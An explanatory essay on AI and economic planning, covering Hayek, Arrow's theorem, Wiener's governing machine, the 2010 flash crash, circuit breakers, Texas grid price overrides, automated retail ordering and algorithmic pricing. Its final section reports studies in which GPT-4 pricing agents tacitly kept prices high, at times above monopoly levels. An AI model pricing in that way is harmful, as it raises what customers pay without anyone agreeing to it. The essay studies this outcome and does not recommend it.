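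Some planning problems remain mathematically hard even with faster computers. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a lot of fuel however few people are on board, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. Fixed costs like these break the linear assumption that costs rise in proportion to output, and no known method is guaranteed to solve such problems quickly at large sizes. Airlines solve them well enough for their own fleets, but planning every industry at once would be much harder. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient, so they don't by themselves favour markets.

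### Does AI favour central decisions?

A faster solver can't use knowledge that never reaches the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI could weaken this part of Hayek's objection too. First, AI can turn know-how into data. If a program learned to grade cotton from sensor readings and the past judgments of Asimov's cotton buyers, head office could use the buyers' skill. Second, AI lets head office make sense of far more information than any group of managers could.

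In their model, a headquarters deals with local managers, such as those in a café chain. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the chain and its managers together produce more when she owns the café. If others can acquire it, central ownership may be better, because headquarters can coordinate the cafés' decisions.

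In the model, *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. The factor *λ* measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs the cafés together. The fraction *α* is the share of the benefit of that effort that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

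With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the yield by about 6 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to multiply the yield by about 1.2.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI can do all the mental work that people can, and that managers can't team up unless headquarters takes part. The second assumption excludes direct deals between cafés, so the model can't show that a headquarters would do better than a market.

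Their evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a program that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees saw their share of US retail spending fall from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. This decline fits the idea that computers favour large firms, but other changes may have favoured them too, and nearly all of the decline happened before modern AI.

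Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several things that could keep decisions local. AI may handle rare cases badly, a distant controller may react too slowly, the law may require a human decision, or people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the problem with rare cases to shrink as AI improves.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. In a restaurant chain, much of the know-how that is hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI made headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. Much depends on whether powerful AI spreads widely, and Goldfarb sees no specific reason in the chapter he is answering to think it won't.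 He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

Those doubts are reasonable. Everyone in a café chain can measure success in money, and Shalizi thinks this is why planning works inside firms. A country has no such measure, because if it tried to maximize its total profit, its planners would first have to set the prices that determine what counts as profit.

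### Who decides what counts?

The planner in the bakery needs two numbers, the points for bread and the points for cake. A planner for the Soviet economy would have needed 12 million numbers, and more if a coat counted for more in a cold city than in a warm one. No one has considered preferences about 12 million things. Kantorovich avoided this problem by assuming that the proportions were already fixed, such as three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose them.

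Voting may not produce a single answer, even with very few options. Suppose the town's planner can put one of three goals first, and the voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor families | Cheap bread | A full granary | Good farm incomes |
| People who remember a famine | A full granary | Good farm incomes | Cheap bread |
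| Farmers | Good farm incomes | Cheap bread | A full granary |

Two of the town's three groups prefer cheap bread to a full granary, two prefer a full granary to good farm incomes, and two prefer good farm incomes to cheap bread. Whichever goal the planner adopts, two-thirds of the town would prefer one particular alternative. If the town votes between two goals and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the goal.

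The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
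- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

A town can avoid Arrow's result by giving up one of the conditions. For instance, it could let voters show how strongly they feel, but then somebody has to decide how to compare a poor family's hunger with a farmer's lost income. People can reasonably disagree about that comparison, and more computing power won't resolve the disagreement.

Markets give more weight to people with more money, as the Bengal famine showed. Shalizi says this weighting is as much a choice of values as giving planners an objective function, and he calls it an ugly choice. An AI planner that inferred people's wants from their purchases would have the same bias.

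Designers can also make the choice without much discussion. Samothrakis scores a plan by the smallest share of any promised good that any group of citizens receives. Under his rule, a plan that gives every group 90% of its promised food scores higher than one that gives 99 groups all of it and the last group half. The second plan would score higher under a rule based on the average, because it delivers 99.5% of the food if the groups are equal in size. Many people would agree with Samothrakis but might still want a say in the choice, and he explicitly leaves the democratic question out of his paper.

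Citizens could vote on a short summary of each plan and leave the details to officials or a program. Shalizi objects that the details depend on values as much as the summary does. A vote for "more health care" doesn't settle how much goes to village dentists. In the Soviet Union, such choices depended on bargaining and favouritism among officials.

His objection is strongest against a plan that tries to settle everything. A town can gain some control by voting on a few limits and leaving the rest alone. Suppose it is considering a rule that the bakery must make at least 45 batches of bread. With 3 points for each batch of bread and 2 for each batch of cake, the best plan under the rule is 45 batches of bread and 10 of cake, which scores 155 instead of 160. Voters can use the program to see before they vote that they would be giving up ten batches of cake for five more of bread. People rarely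 get this information from a market, though they would still argue about whether the extra bread is worth it.

### The governing machine

On 28 December 1948, when hardly any computers existed, the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran an article about a machine that could govern. Its author, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar interested in logic. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines, which had come out only two months earlier (Triclot, 2010, *La machine à gouverner*).

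*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that opposes such technology, reproduces Dubarle's article. Dubarle imagines a machine that collects information about production and markets, predicts what people will do and works out the state's best response. He treats politics as a game in which the state becomes the best-informed player. The state could then offer every other player a choice between ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence. In Asimov's story, published two years after the article, Calvin has much the same theory about the Machines.

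Dubarle thought such a machine was some way off, because people change their behaviour in response to events, including predictions. Opinion polls had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He could think of only two ways to make people predictable enough. A few skilled players could keep most people ignorant, or people could willingly hand their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that made the masses happy on average through deliberate injustice, which he thought would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

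Wiener (1950) quotes the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and takes it seriously, but his main concern is how people would use such machines. In the revised edition of 1954, he writes that the real danger is that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use them to increase their control over everyone else. He considers the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He also warns that leaders might govern as if people were machines, even without computers. Wiener complains that Americans prize "know-how" and neglect "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

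He didn't fear the machine itself, because the machines of his day were crude, but that reason doesn't hold for far more capable ones. His worry about the machines' owners doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. It applies most to an obedient planner, because the better such a planner works, the more power it gives its controllers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how this power could grow without anyone seizing the state. Large firms can afford more lobbying, and firms whose AI systems search and summarize the news can influence what voters know about those firms. They conclude that the political danger depends less on centralization than on whether those in charge are accountable. Goldfarb thinks competition between AI developers and freely available models would limit any one firm's power, though he warns that they would also give more people access to dangerous tools.

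The bakery's owner could change the plan by changing one number. If she quietly raised the points for cake from 2 to 7, the best plan would be 40 batches of cake and no bread. The townspeople would see empty bread shelves, but she could blame the harvest. They could catch her if the law made her publish the points and the data. Checking that a linear program's answer is the best one takes far less work than finding it, so an opposition party or a newspaper could do it. But they could not learn from this check whether the points were fair, and they would also need the power to change them.

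## What happened to control when exchanges, power grids and supply chains were automated?

The bakery's plan is invented, but stock exchanges, power grids and large retailers have worked in a similar way for years. People write the rules, and programs apply them faster than anyone can follow. All three have also failed in public, and those failures show what people could do about them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

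When several orders on an exchange offer the same best price, the matching program usually fills the one that arrived first. The exchange writes such rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve them for shares in the United States. The rules determine who trades with whom, but they set no goal for the price.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, the securities and futures regulators, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

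| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | With markets already nervous about Greek debt, a fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency trading programs are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency programs, which never hold many contracts for long, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 they have built up. The price drops by about 3%. |
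| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency programs trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price drops another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders have fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. The futures exchange's computer stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
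| 2:51 | The fund manager's program finishes, having kept selling while the price recovered. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

The fund manager's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 4,500. If other programs then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, the target rose to 9,000, even though no new buyer had appeared. The firm could have sold as it had in an earlier sale of similar size, by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while this entire sale took 20 minutes.

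At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs E-mini trading, paused the market for five seconds. Trading stopped automatically under a standing rule for when one fall threatened to set off more, without anyone at the exchange deciding to pause it. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going on, but during the pause some of the selling eased and buyers' orders arrived.

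People did step in on the share market, and that made things worse. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after a large price move so that staff could check whether their data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Many of the firms then stopped trading altogether. Others traded by hand, but couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but together they left some shares with hardly any buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few well-known companies' shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

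The importance of the one large sale is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with misleading other traders, on that day and many other days, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though many economists doubt that he did much to cause the crash. Trading records suggest that high-frequency programs behaved much as they had on the three days before, so the crash did not require a malfunction. Like the ordering programs that empty a city's shelves, the trading programs did what their owners had built them to do, and nobody controlled the combined result.

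### Trading halts since 2010

The United States already had a rule for halting the whole market, adopted after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987, but it didn't stop trading in 2010. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of exchanges and the brokers' regulator, the Dow had to fall 10% to trigger the first kind of halt, and it fell about 9%. That halt also wasn't available after 2:30 p.m., so a somewhat deeper fall wouldn't have stopped trading either.

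Exchanges and the SEC rewrote the rule for halting the stock market. Under the version in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. They also banned placeholder bids and added limits on sudden price moves in individual stocks.

The new rule first came into use in March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading.

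| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt. The Working Group still concluded that the halts had calmed trading, because quoted prices fluctuated less once the market reopened. That is reasonable evidence, but the exchanges were judging their own rule with advice from large trading firms, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those four days without the halts. The slowest step was the only one still done by hand. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange waited for word on a conference call and stopped futures trading about a minute after the share markets had halted. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

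China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to the Indian think tank C3S. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the market fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. and quickly reached the 7% limit once trading resumed. CISI's *Circuit breakers* reports that three days later the market was open for 29 minutes. The regulator then suspended the rule.

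According to CISI, the halts gave people a reason to sell. Someone who needs cash this afternoon might normally wait out a 4% fall, but if trading may stop at 5%, it is safer for her to sell immediately. Her sale then pushes prices closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a trading halt. In the model, investors fear being stuck with shares during a halt, so near the trigger the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes a halt more likely. This is known as the magnet effect. The paper also examines E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and finds that, as the model predicted, prices swung more and trading increased as the market approached a halt. Prices swing more in most steep falls, though, so the data are consistent with the magnet effect but don't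 prove it.

The exchanges' trade association, WFE, found instead that traders held back just before the American halts of March 2020. However, three of those four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush to sell. Studies of China also disagree. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and increased volatility, while *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* found no magnet effect between the two triggers. Hui Chen, interviewed by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, advises setting the trigger further away in markets that normally swing a lot, and looking for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. China's trigger was tighter than America's, even though its market was more volatile.

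South Korea has recently had the most practice at halting trading. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes after falls of 8% and 15%, and closes for the day at 20%. It had halted its main market six times before 2026, according to Herald Business (2026). By 29 July it had done so at least eight more times, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). It did so again on 15 October, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). The causes were outside the exchange, including war in the Middle East and doubts about spending on AI.

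The halts had no consistent effect. On 4 March, shares ended up falling 12% (MoneyWeek, *Stock market circuit breaker*, 2026). Five days later, they recovered after the halt and closed about 6% down (Financial News, *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes at 1,100*, 2026). In June, selling continued after a halt until the index was down nearly 10% (DSIJ, *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*).

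Exchanges can also stop automated orders while people keep trading. On 7 July the Korean exchange blocked programs' sell orders for five minutes in the morning, but the market still fell 8% by early afternoon, as India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) reports. Thailand's exchange went further on 4 March, asking its members after an 8% fall to stop sending computer-generated orders for the rest of the day, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026).

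Halts therefore give people a little control over how fast prices fall but hardly any over how far they fall. A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in 2010 because the price had dropped for lack of buyers, who soon came back. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a longer pause could not have changed that.

### How a program dispatches electricity

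Power grids leave less time to correct errors than share trading does, because electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. A town might have two power stations that can each produce 100 megawatts, with station A charging $20 per megawatt-hour and station B charging $50. A program sets each station's output to minimize the total cost.

1. On a mild day the town needs 150 megawatts. The program runs A at its full 100 and B at 50, which costs $4,500 an hour. One more megawatt-hour would have to come from B, so the price for everyone is $50.
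2. The next day, the power line from A can safely carry only 80 megawatts. The program cuts A to 80 and raises B to 70. The cost rises to $5,100, so protecting the line costs $600 an hour.
3. With the line repaired, a cold night pushes demand to 230 megawatts, which is 30 more than both stations can produce. The control room cuts off homes that need 40 megawatts, to leave a little to spare. The homes still connected need 190, so the program runs A at 100 and B at 90, and the price is $50 again.

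The third price is misleading. Some homes have lost power in the cold, yet electricity costs the same as on the mild day, because the program counts only the demand that is still connected. To address this, many grids add a scarcity charge to the price when spare capacity runs low. The charge gives power companies a financial reason to keep extra stations ready and factories a reason to use less. But if the formula measures only spare capacity, cutting off homes can lower the charge when power is scarcest, because the drop in demand makes the grid look less stretched.

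### Texas overrules the price

ERCOT, a nonprofit company, runs the Texas grid and recalculates which power stations should run about every five minutes. The Public Utility Commission, whose members the governor appoints, oversees the rules, including the maximum price. In February 2021 the maximum was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average price of under $30 in 2020.

In the early hours of 15 February, power stations failed during a severe winter storm, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers off. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. During the outages, the computed price at times fell as low as about $1,200. The Texas Tribune reported that the commissioners believed the pricing tool was malfunctioning. They ordered ERCOT to set the price at the full $9,000, reasoning that power is as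 scarce as it can be when people are going without it.

Texas regulators raised prices to bring more generators online and persuade large industrial users to cut back, according to FOX 4's *Texas Supreme Court sides with state regulators hiking prices*. It's doubtful that the order produced much extra power. Higher prices couldn't get frozen power stations running, and a federal inquiry later blamed frozen equipment and fuel shortages for about three-quarters of the failures.

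ERCOT stopped ordering blackouts just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on the 19th. The state's independent market monitor, the consultancy Potomac Economics, objected to the price in those last 33 hours or so. It estimated that they added about $16 billion to the cost of electricity, based on the extra price multiplied by all the power used. The monitor later said that correcting the price would shift only several billion dollars between companies, since many had bought power in advance or were both buyers and sellers. It asked the commission to make the correction, but the chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, refused, saying the effects were impossible to undo.

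The courts took more than three years to decide whether the override was legal. The power company Luminant, which said it had lost more than a billion dollars in the freeze, sued the commission. In March 2023 an appeals court ruled that the commission had gone too far, because setting the price at the cap meant "eliminat[ing] competition entirely" (quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods). In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court reversed this ruling by seven votes to none, according to E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*. It held that market pricing sometimes has to give way to keeping the grid running and that the commission should judge when, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The commission could still correct the old prices, but it didn't have to. In a separate 2023 case, the court had ruled five to four that nobody could sue ERCOT over the storm, according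 to OK Energy Today's *ERCOT wins Supreme Court support in lawsuits stemming from 2021 winter storm* (2023).

The political response to the storm came faster than the courts' response. Every commissioner resigned or lost the job, and the maximum price was lowered to $5,000, The Dallas Express reports. The commission also approved a standing rule that automatically sets the price at the maximum in such emergencies, as the commissioners had previously done by order. Wind-power companies challenged that rule and an appeals court struck it down, but the Supreme Court also reversed that decision, according to TCJL. The companies lost on a question of jurisdiction, as Pitts and Liebmann (2024) explain in *Liebmann and Pitts Discuss Impact of New Texas Supreme Court Decisions*, so the ruling is little guide to whether the rule is wise.

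People set the $9,000 price, replacing a much lower one that the program had computed, so automation was not to blame. People had also chosen years earlier to let a market set wholesale prices rather than keep the regulated monopolies that many other states still have. The Texas override worked as an override should, taking effect within hours. Its weakness was that it depended on the judgment of a few officials, and customers had no quick way to overrule them.

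### Ordering stock at Amazon

A retailer's ordering program has to deal with two possible mistakes, buying too little and buying too much. Suppose a shop pays $40 for a coat, sells it for $60, and gets $30 for any coat left at the end of winter. Each missed sale costs it $20 and each leftover coat costs it $10. The most profitable order is one that covers demand with a probability of

20 ÷ (20 + 10) = 2/3

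If the forecast is that a shop is equally likely to sell any number of coats from 1 to 90, it should order 60. If an executive then decides that each disappointed shopper also costs $70 in lost future business, the target probability of having enough coats becomes 90 ÷ 100, and the shop should order 81. The executive's $70 figure can change the order for every product the company sells, whereas a manager who is optimistic about this winter's coats can change one order.

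Amazon used to have thousands of retail staff who forecast demand, decided how much to buy and negotiated with suppliers. During the 2010s it moved much of this work to software in an initiative called "Hands off the Wheel". Spencer Soper, writing for Bloomberg in 2018, and Alex Kantrowitz, in his book *Always Day One* (2020), described the change based on interviews with former employees. At first, managers could freely change the software's orders. Later, their bosses expected them to justify changes and set targets for leaving more decisions to the software. Some managers moved to jobs designing or improving Amazon's systems. Managers could still overrule the software, but doing so could count against them, much as Asimov's executives could disobey but lost their positions for it.

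Amazon's top managers kept much more power to override their automated systems. When shoppers rushed to buy household goods in March 2020, the company stopped accepting most other products into its American warehouses for about three weeks to make room for staples and medical supplies. Many small firms that sell through Amazon suddenly couldn't send in their stock and had no vote on the decision.

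### Do people's overrides help?

People in many other companies still often overrule forecasting software. In a survey of 149 forecasters that Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin published in 2007, only about a quarter of forecasts came from a statistical method alone. People had adjusted the rest, averaged them with their own estimates or made them entirely by judgment.

In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers later bought. People's adjustments to the software's forecasts made them more accurate on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments helped most, probably because people made them when they had information that the software lacked, such as an upcoming promotion. Small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate, and so did many upward ones, which suggests that people liked to tinker and were too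 optimistic.

Human judgment did worse in a later field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020). A car-parts retailer let its buyers overrule a program's choices of what to stock, and the overrides reduced profits by nearly 6% on average. They helped with newer products whose sales were growing, where past data are a poor guide, but did harm with older ones. Both studies suggest that people should intervene less often, and mainly when they have information that the program lacks.

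Profit and accuracy are also narrow ways to judge an override. Karel van Donselaar and colleagues found in 2010 that managers at a supermarket chain regularly moved the software's orders from busy days to quieter ones. The managers wanted to spread out the work of stacking shelves. The software's objective function didn't include that work, so by its standard the changes were mistakes.

People can also use an override to hide a problem. The American retailer Target opened its first shops in Canada in 2013, with an ordering system full of wrong product data. Warehouses overflowed while shelves stood empty, and the company closed all 133 shops two years later. The journalist Joe Castaldo reported in 2016 that bosses had judged some of the company's analysts by how rarely their products ran out. The analysts found that if they switched off automatic ordering for a product, the system stopped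 reporting it as out of stock, which improved their figures even though the shelves were still empty.

### Control over decisions and control over rules

The table applies the five tests to the three systems.

| Test | Share prices | Electricity in Texas | A large retailer's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people choose the goal? | Only limits on sudden moves | Yes, including the maximum price | Yes, each company for itself |
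| Does the outcome follow their choice? | Partly: trading stops, but the fall may go on | Largely in normal weather, poorly in the 2021 storm | Largely, if the data are right |
| Can they tell what is happening and why? | Often only later: the report on 2010 took nearly five months | Mostly, though the price was misleading in the storm | Head office usually can, shoppers can't |
| Can they correct it in time? | Within seconds only through rules written beforehand | Prices within hours, broken power stations much more slowly | Usually within days |
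| Whose choice counts? | Exchanges', trading firms' and regulators' | State officials' | Executives' |

In all three systems, people gave up most individual decisions but kept the power to write the rules behind them. For some purposes, that gives them more control. In 1987, no rule stopped the stock market from falling 22.6%, but today's rules would close the market before it fell that far. An executive who wants fewer empty shelves can change one number instead of persuading thousands of managers. This fits the account of meaningful human control in which people can control a machine even when they are far from it in space and time.

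But someone who controls only the rules has to think of a situation before it happens. American exchanges hadn't planned for a 9% fall after 2:30 p.m., and Texas hadn't planned for a formula that made blackouts look like spare capacity. People corrected both rules only after the damage. The exchanges could cancel trades made at a penny a share, but in Texas people had already frozen to death. The American trading-halt rules changed after the crises of 1987, 1997 and 2010, and each version dealt best with the crisis before it. This slow form of control suits problems that come back in a similar form and do limited harm the first time.

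Writing rules also takes fewer people than making decisions. An Amazon manager who used to choose how many coats to buy lost that choice to her employer. Whether the public lost anything depends on who controlled the outcome before. Shoppers never chose Amazon's orders, so they lost little. Texans can vote for the governor who appoints the commission, and within months the people who had misjudged the price were out of office. Public control over share trading falls between these two cases, because the SEC answers to elected politicians, but the exchanges and trading firms that proposed and reviewed the halt rules answer mainly to their owners and customers.

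The five-second trading pause in Chicago worked because the exchange's engineers knew what they were guarding against. Investigators could blame the fund manager's instruction to sell 9% of trading volume at any price because it was short enough to read. People can fix a rule like that once they find it. That is much harder when a program has learned its own strategy, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

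## What happens when learning software sets prices and bargains for people?

Some owners give their pricing programs a goal, usually profit, but no written strategy. The programs try different prices and increasingly choose the ones that earned the most. Two such programs competing for the same customers can end up keeping prices high, even though nobody told them to and they don't communicate with each other.

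Imagine two bakeries that each let a program choose a high or a low price for bread every morning. The table shows invented figures for one bakery's daily profit.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery charges the high price** | €100 | €30 |
| **Bakery charges the low price** | €120 | €60 |

If the bakeries competed for only one day, each would earn more at the low price whatever the other did, so both would charge it and make €60. Over many days, a price cut today can change what the rival charges tomorrow.

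A simple learning method called Q-learning takes this into account by keeping a score for each price in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the day before. The score estimates today's profit plus all later profit, with each day counting 10% less than the one before it. Every evening the program adjusts the score for the price it charged:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (today's profit + 0.9 × best score for tomorrow − old score)

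Suppose that after many random trials, both programs have come to charge the high price if yesterday's two prices were the same and the low price if they differed. Charging the high price every day brings in €100 a day, which gives a score of 1,000.

Now one program tries a cut. It makes €120 today. Tomorrow both charge the low price and make €60, and the day after that both return to the high price. The cut is therefore worth

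120 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.81 × 1,000 = 984

The program may have started with a score of 1,050 for cutting its price, perhaps because its rival used to ignore cuts. One cut lowers that score to about 1,043. After 14 cuts, the score is below 1,000, and the program stops cutting except when it experiments.

The programs could also have ended up charging the low price every day. That pattern would have lasted too, because a bakery that raised its price alone would make only €30. Whether the town gets cheap or expensive bread depends on how the programs happened to learn.

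### From simulations to petrol stations

The finding that such programs can keep prices high comes from simulations. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning programs against each other in a standard economic model of competing sellers. In the basic version, two sellers pay 1 for each unit. Ordinary competition would bring the price to about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically captured about 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. A price cut led to a period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones, much as with the bakeries.

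There were good reasons to doubt that this would happen in real shops. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would be decades for a shop that changed its prices every hour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing, and cites work in which programs that experimented enough did not keep prices high. But the result isn't limited to Q-learning. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Frick tested a newer method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. Its successful runs also relied on rewards and punishments.

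The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed prices, because German stations must report every price change to the competition authority, but they had no list of software users. They looked instead for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and sooner after a rival did. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted software but not when only one had, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts. In a 2020 draft of the study, the researchers estimated the rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

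The delay suggests that the programs were learning to respond to each other, since software that only calculated better prices should have raised margins sooner. This is an inference, because the researchers couldn't inspect the software and had to work out who was using it.

Software can raise prices without learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites 2023 work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, all of them charge more. A slower seller has little reason to cut its price if a rival's program will match the cut within minutes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) similarly argues that prices can stay high without any threat of punishment, because a firm that installs a program commits itself to a way of reacting that other firms can plan around.

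### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds because their general training already lets them reason about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. It received data on its own costs, sales and profits and both sellers' past prices, but was not told that its competitor was a computer. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

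The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. One version stressed profit again. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first. They were sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

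The agents wrote down their plans after every round, so Fish and colleagues could test whether plans to avoid price wars helped raise prices. They restarted the runs from an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main experiment used a model from 2023, but they report that the results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

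Fish and colleagues cite a study in which human managers with strong cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their competitors and got into price wars. Software may therefore let every shop set prices as a skilled manager would, which would benefit shops at their customers' expense.

High prices are not inevitable, though. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They first paired seven conventional learning methods in all 28 combinations, including each method against itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had prices close to cost. Language models ended up in very different places depending on how the researchers set them up:

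- Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high.
- Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, moved towards cost.

A shop owner's technical choice about data could thus greatly affect what customers pay without the owner knowing it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't judge a pricing agent by its instructions and underlying model alone. Real markets are more varied than most experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent gives more weight to the quick profit from cutting its price.

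### What the law covers

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but a firm may charge a high price on its own. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with software. His case was simple because he and his competitors had agreed to fix prices, whereas the two bakeries' programs never agreed to anything.

Authorities have made the most progress where competitors share software or data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and it used private data from competing landlords to calculate them. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least a year old.

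New York and California also passed laws in October 2025. New York's law prohibits landlords from coordinating rents through software. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers other products as well. It forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a price-fixing agreement, or to coerce others into following the algorithm's recommended prices. But sharing software isn't always illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences alone did not restrain competition.

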